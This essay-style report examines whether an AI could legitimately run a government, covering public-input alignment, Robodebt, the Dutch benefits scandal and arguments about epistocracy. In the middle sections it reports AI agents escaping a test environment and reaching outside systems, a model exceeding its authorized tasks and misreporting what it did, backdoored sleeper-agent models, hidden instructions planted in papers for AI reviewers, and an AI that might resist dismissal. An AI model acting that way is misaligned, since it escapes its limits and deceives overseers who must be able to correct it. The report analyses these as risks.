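Developers have also asked the public what principles a model should follow. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers collected principles from about 1,000 Americans through Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, and then trained a model to follow them. On a standard test, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the developer's own rules. The experiment showed that public input can change a model, but the volunteers had no authority to speak for the country.

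In a broader effort, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. The participants' and model's rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around a few subjects, including political content, the subject that matters most in government. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to adopt, and did not check the final wording with the participants. The company itself doubts whether such an automated process gives its rules enough legitimacy.

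The larger difficulty is that OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. Nearly everyone wants an AI to be honest, but that does not help anyone choose between A and B. Where people disagree, someone has to combine their preferences, and majority voting may not give a clear answer. Suppose there is also a policy C, and a third of the public ranks the policies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Legislatures deal with such conflicts through bargaining, fixed procedures and elections, but a survey of model users has no equivalent.

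Mazeika and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of consulting people by simulating a citizens' assembly and training a model towards the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias in their tests. But language models stood in for the citizens, so any group that language models represent badly would be badly represented in the assembly too.

### Human leaders have values too

A natural reply is that no human leader is neutral either. A finance minister who grew up poor may prefer one policy over another without ever spelling out how she weighs them, and few people would call her unfit for office because of it. By that standard, it is unfair to reject an AI because it leans one way.

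Voters choose leaders partly for their values. A party that promises lower taxes has told people roughly how it would weigh competing priorities, and people who disagree can vote for someone else. Voters rarely agree with a party on everything, and leaders sometimes hide what they think or change their minds. But voters can vote against a leader who governs by different values from the ones she campaigned on, whereas they have no vote on the staff who approve an AI model's rules.

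This argument is weaker against an AI adviser, because voters do not elect civil servants. Ministers already rely on economists whose training inclines them to favour one measure of welfare over another. But a minister usually has several advisers and knows something about each one's views. If every department uses the same model, their advice will all have the same slant, and the opposition may be consulting that model too.

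In one respect, an AI's values are easier to examine than a politician's. Researchers can put thousands of paired questions to a model before it starts work, which no candidate would agree to, and repeat them later to see whether it has changed. A party could even publish the instructions and weights of its proposed AI adviser and let people vote on them. But the vote would mean little if the developer could replace the model halfway through the term. A government would need the right to keep the version it had tested, or at least to test the new one before using it.

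## Who would control an AI executive, and could its rule be legitimate?

A government that keeps using the version of a model it tested must still ensure that the model stays within its legal powers. A minister may spend only what parliament has approved, must obey the courts, and can't run another minister's department. Ministers mostly respect these limits, partly because officials may refuse an unlawful order and partly because breaking the law can end a career. An AI executive would have no career to lose, and if copies of the system had replaced the officials, there might be nobody to refuse an unlawful order.

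### Staying within its authority

AI agents acted outside their permitted scope several times in 2026. In one case, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

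GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An executive needs persistence, because much of the job is overcoming delay. But an AI executive ordered to cut hospital waiting times should work around a slow supplier and obey a court that suspends part of its plan, even though both are obstacles to its target.

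OpenAI found the problem before release, and the press reports give no failure rates, so it is hard to say how often a model like this would exceed its authority in government work. Stopping a system takes time even when people notice a problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident with a different OpenAI model, in which an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An AI executive approving one payment a minute would have approved more than 150 by then.

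A government can therefore enforce some limits outside the model. For example, a bank can require a second signature for any payment above £1 million, whatever the system concludes about its own authority. Finance departments already control human officials in this way. But an executive normally directs the people who run such controls, so an AI executive might be able to relax them. A body it can't command, such as an audit office that answers to parliament, would have to run them instead. That body would also need its own records, since agents in the simulated governments described earlier falsified theirs.

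### Who would hold the power behind it

An AI executive's developer could steer it, and so could the official who writes its instructions or anyone able to deceive it. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, supports a form of AI rule but accepts that putting an AI in power in a sense also gives power to the companies that make it, most of which want to maximise profit.

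A developer can alter a model or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the chatbot that Victor Miller wanted to run Cheyenne. A government could keep a copy on its own computers, but it would still depend on how the developer had trained the model. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when the instructions gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A ministry that tested such a model only with the year given as 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

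The official who writes the instructions might have even more influence. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the replies were odd. But if someone told a government's system to give slightly less weight to patients' travel time, rural hospitals would start to close and few people would know why.

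A minister who needs human civil servants to carry out a plan has to tell many of them about it, and some may object, resign or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders' need for other people's cooperation has long made it hard for a small group to seize power, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials could remove this protection. The people whom Neustadt's presidents had to persuade can also refuse to help a president break the law.

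Outsiders could manipulate the system through the documents it reads. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the work, some in white text on a white background. A firm bidding for a motorway contract could hide similar instructions in its bid. A ministry can strip hidden text from files, and developers train models to ignore such instructions, but neither defence stops every attempt.

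In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher is not reassured by the idea that AI rule might be ordinary rule by the group of people who can steer the system. Even the programmers may not understand everything a complex system does, and if they did, they would be an unelected elite with no obvious right to govern.

### Why the law requires a person, reasons and a review

Suppose a benefits office refuses a disabled man's claim. To challenge the refusal, he needs to know who made it and under what legal power, because a court has to order somebody to reconsider. He needs reasons, or he can't tell whether the office got his income wrong or misread the law. He also needs someone independent who can overturn the decision.

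Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests. A government office might try to avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

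Australian social security law allows a computer program to make decisions and treats them as decisions of the department's secretary. An Australian court took a different approach in the 2018 case *Pintarich*, after a tax official entered details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter appeared to say that a single payment would settle a man's debt, including the interest. Most of the judges held that there was no decision to cancel the interest, because nobody had actually reached that conclusion, so the man could not rely on the letter.

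A law can name a person who is responsible for a machine's decisions, but this protects the public only if that person understands the decisions well enough to stop bad ones.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which divides a person's yearly income evenly across the year.

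Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. She earns nothing in the second half, so she is entitled to all of it. But her yearly income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. On that figure, her benefit should have been

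500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75,

so the program concludes that she received $425 too much in each of 13 fortnights. It sends her a debt notice for $5,525, although she owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but many people on benefits have irregular ones.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the political rivals of the ministers responsible, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according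 to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The software caused very little of this. It used no AI and did the arithmetic its designers had specified. Automation let the department send far more notices than its staff could have checked, but people chose income averaging, which the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called "patently unreliable" in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They also left welfare recipients to disprove the debts, often with payslips from years before. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence that officials ignored serious legal advice. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, yet according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government persisted until November 2019, about three years after heavy public criticism began.

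The Federal Court ruled against the scheme that month, and in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion. Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies alone at A$971 million.

Holding individuals responsible took much longer. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that in July 2023 the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, recommended action against several people. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six officials referred to it, according to the Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. By then a separate inquiry had found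 that seven current or former public servants had breached their obligations, and the inquiry's final count in September was twelve.

A former High Court judge reconsidered the anti-corruption commission's refusal to investigate and reversed it in 2025, according to Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals*. The investigators heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, a critical opinion piece from March 2026, says coverage of the report all but exonerated Scott Morrison, a former social services minister who later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, a senior public servant.

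Lawyers, tribunals and recipients had already explained why Robodebt's income averaging fails for people with irregular incomes. A good language model in 2026 could probably have explained it too, but another warning might have made no difference. Robodebt stopped because a court could examine the method and officials had to obey its ruling. The unlawful step would be harder to find in a more complicated system.

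### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an algorithm was more directly at fault. The tax authority used a learning algorithm to score parents' applications for childcare allowance for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high. This encourages automation bias, because an official who can't see the reason for a warning has little to check it against.

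However, the algorithm only selected people for investigation. Most of the harm came from officials' decisions and the laws they applied. A parent who had left out a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials labelled many of these parents as fraudsters and refused to let them repay in affordable instalments. The highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until 2019. An early government estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the number rose as more families applied for compensation.

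A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. Rutte's party won the election in March and he remained prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist, but taxpayers ultimately paid both fines.

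Neither country punished many people, but investigators could question those involved, and the Australian commission heard 115 witnesses. After a failure by an AI executive, a commission could read the system's full record, which would be more complete than a minister's memory. It could also run the system again with one fact changed, which is impossible with a minister. But the system's explanation of its actions might be plausible and wrong. The commission would still need to find the people who had chosen the system, written its instructions or ignored its errors, and they could all blame the system instead.

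### Should those who know best rule?

Better control and clearer responsibility would not settle whether an AI had any right to rule. The usual argument for such a right is that those who know best should rule, and that an AI would know best. This is a version of the case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which Plato and John Stuart Mill proposed in different forms.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others. He denies that their knowledge gives them a right to command everyone else, and calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than her patient, but she may operate on him mainly because he consents. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority must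 come from elsewhere.

Estlund gives the example of religion. Suppose Catholic teaching is correct about what the law should be. If knowledge were enough to justify power, Catholics would have the right to rule people who sincerely doubt that teaching. Estlund thinks a justification for power has to be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including some who are mistaken. He does not require everyone's agreement, because that would let a Nazi veto any government.

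This objection is strong wherever reasonable people disagree about values. In the earlier example of two income policies, one produced more in total and the other left the poor better off. If an AI always chose the second, someone who preferred the first could accept all its forecasts and still deny that it knew best. The objection is weaker on questions such as which bridge will fall down first, where a good record of forecasts could persuade nearly everyone that the AI knew best.

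The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a better reason for having power than "because there are more of us". He also pointed out that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities do, and said that some bosses can be legitimate.

Estlund explains democracy's legitimacy with the example of a jury. A jailer must hold a prisoner whom a jury has properly convicted, even if the jailer thinks the verdict is wrong. The verdict binds the jailer because the trial was better than chance at finding the truth, and people with different opinions could accept the procedure. Fairness alone would not be enough, since a coin flip is also fair. He argues similarly that democracy is the most accurate procedure that reasonable people could generally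 accept, though not necessarily the most accurate of all. On this view, an AI that made better decisions than parliament would still lack authority until reasonable people could accept its claim to expertise.

The philosopher Jason Brennan replies that one can defend epistocracy without committing the fallacy. In an article discussed in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that incompetent people should not have power over others, but this does not imply that every expert should. His argument might justify a competence test for ministers, and perhaps for an AI. But passing the test would only make the AI eligible, and choosing it over other competent candidates would need a further reason.

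### Would an AI know best?

No one has yet shown that an AI would know best across government as a whole, because few tests measure how well AI systems bargain with people who can refuse, and none covers a full term in office.

*Authority and Expertise* argues that experts can't justify their power if citizens find it as hard to identify the right expert, or to work out what her orders require, as to judge the issue themselves. The paper also points out that when experts disagree, people may have reason to follow different ones, so no expert has authority over the whole country. This could happen if two leading AI models recommended different budgets. Testing could identify the better model if results came quickly, but a budget's effects take years to appear.

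### Understanding and taking part

Danaher's objection to government by computer algorithms, which he calls "algocracy", would apply even to a system that made excellent decisions. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He thinks this could happen gradually, as governments adopt one useful system after another.

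Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Human storekeepers put similar items together, such as books with books, so anyone can find them. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less room, but workers can find things only by following the software's directions. They know the aim is efficiency but can't follow how the system achieves it. Danaher thinks knowing the general aim is not enough when a government can use force. If a tax agency's algorithm selects someone for investigation, he argues, that person should be able to examine and criticise the factors it used.

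In principle, developers could build systems that people understand. Danaher gives three reasons why this is hard: companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers may not be able to interpret, and new algorithms interact with many existing ones. He was writing about systems that search large datasets for patterns. A language model can produce an explanation of its output in ordinary words, but the explanation may not match how it produced that output.

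Danaher also recognises that an algorithm could find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and that a carefully designed one might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He therefore doubts that governments should simply reject such systems.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate through the violations it leads to, of the public's rights and of the government's duties to the public, rather than by itself. An unexplained traffic-light schedule probably violates nobody's rights, but an unexplained refusal of asylum may leave the applicant unable to appeal. This account makes the objection to opacity more precise, but the objection still covers many of an executive's most serious decisions.

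The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives another reason for openness in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests, so a government should treat citizens as equals in a way they can see. By this standard, if the benefits office refuses the man's claim, its reasons should connect the law that parliament passed with the facts of his case, and he should be able to obtain them. "People with similar records are often ineligible" is not enough, even if true, because it does not show whether he meets the legal conditions. The government would not have to publish every internal document or line of code.

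### Removing a bad ruler

Elections also let a majority throw out rulers who harm it, which the economist Pierre Lemieux considered democracy's main advantage. Writing for Econlib in 2024, he imagined that an AI might control a budget better than existing governments do, but thought it could hardly reproduce this advantage. Citizens might control the AI only by training it at the start or unplugging it later.

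A simple model shows how valuable removal can be. Suppose that half of all new rulers turn out to be good and half bad. At each election, voters remove 80% of bad rulers and mistakenly remove 30% of good ones. A bad ruler then has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of giving way to a good one, and a good ruler has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance of giving way to a bad one. In the long run, the share of terms with a good ruler is

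0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15) = 73%.

Voters in this model make many mistakes and can't predict who will be a good ruler, yet they get good rulers about 73% of the time. A permanent AI ruler would need the same chance of being good to match that average. If it turned out to be bad, the country would have a bad ruler in every term.

Real voters may do worse than this. Achen and Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters punish governments for droughts and floods. If voters removed good and bad rulers equally often, elections would bring no improvement in this model, though they would still prevent a bad ruler from staying forever.

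Elections also give rulers who want to keep their jobs a reason to govern well. This incentive is hard to reproduce in an AI. A system that is indifferent to dismissal would lack it, while one that has learned to avoid dismissal would have a reason to hide its failures or interfere with the vote. Designers would probably do better to make the system indifferent and rely on voters to replace it.

### The case for an AI technocracy

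Sætra makes the most developed case for AI rule. He argues that a society should settle its basic values and adopt the policies that best serve them, and that AI may become better than people at finding such policies in some areas. Where it does, he argues, AI should have authority over policy, while people keep control of the goals.

He asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box". A society gives it goals and limits, and in rigorous tests its policies clearly outperform those of human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He thinks the society would have good reason to use it. A machine would also lack a politician's self-interest. The table gives his replies to five objections and a difficulty with each reply.

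| Objection | Sætra's reply | Difficulty with the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People need to take part in politics | Few take a full part now, and debates about basic values would be easier to join | Many people enter politics over one policy, such as a hospital closure |
| People won't accept a government they have no part in | They would choose the goals and could help design the algorithms | A goal such as "help the poor" leaves much of the decision open |
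| Machines should not make decisions about people's wellbeing | Software already affects wellbeing, and what matters is who answers for it | Much of that software advises someone who can refuse |
| Nobody can understand the system | Politicians can't follow all their experts' reasoning either, and can judge by results | A policy's results may take years and have several causes |
| Nobody would be accountable | A human council or the system's makers could be | A council may depend on the system for the information it needs to supervise it |

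Sætra is right to compare AI with existing governments, which also make decisions that few people understand. Danaher replies that an existing problem is no reason to accept a more serious version of it. Sætra's case also depends on people being able to supervise the system, intervene in a crisis and scale back its role. He mentions that many models trained on normal behaviour performed poorly during the Covid-19 pandemic. He says his argument fails if AI does not turn out to be better at policy.

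Sætra's argument is a stronger case for delegating some decisions to AI than for having an AI head of government. It relies on separating goals from means, but setting priorities is a large part of an executive's job, and Sætra accepts that technical choices are political too. In a later Pondering AI interview, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that every democracy contains some technocracy but "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

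### An AI that voters choose and can dismiss

Estlund's objection applies to rulers who claim power because of what they know, but an AI executive could instead get its power from an election. Atkinson (2020), in *Ai for President?*, argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could one day be a legal person and meet the requirements for an American president: being a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old, and resident in the country for 14 years. He suggests a constitutional amendment if people want to rule this out. The doubts about Diella's legal status suggest that other constitutions would need changes to allow an AI executive.

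Atkinson imagines a machine president that wins its first election narrowly, governs wisely, and persuades the country to abolish presidential term limits. By its 29th State of the Union address, it has won its latest election with more than 70% of the vote. The public consents to every step in this story, but after nearly three decades, few people would have experience running the government without the machine, so voters might keep a mediocre system because they feared the alternative.

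For dismissal to be a real option, the AI's authority would have to end automatically on a fixed date unless voters renewed it. The AI would also have to have no control over the election, the courts or the means of switching it off. Opposition parties would need access to its records, and enough human officials would have to remain to run the government while a replacement took over. Voters would also need to know who had proposed the system and written its instructions, so that they could vote those people out too. An AI executive under these conditions would be much easier to defend than one whose rule was justified by its ability, though people would still need to understand its decisions.

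### What surveys have found

Public support for AI rule depends heavily on the survey question. In 2019, IE University in Spain asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. In 2021, it asked people about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, and 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support was higher in Spain (66%) and China (75%), while most people in Britain (69%) and the United States (60%) were opposed.

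The higher figure does not show that support doubled in two years, because the 2021 question combined AI with having fewer politicians, an idea that appeals to many people for reasons unrelated to AI. It was also about members of parliament, not an AI head of government. As summarised here, neither question specified who would control the AI or whether voters could remove it. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, so most respondents had never used AI in its present form.

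People's opinions about safeguards may be more useful to a government. In a survey published in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked roughly 4,000 British adults what would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations were the most popular answer, at 62%, and 59% wanted clear procedures for appealing an AI's decision to a human.
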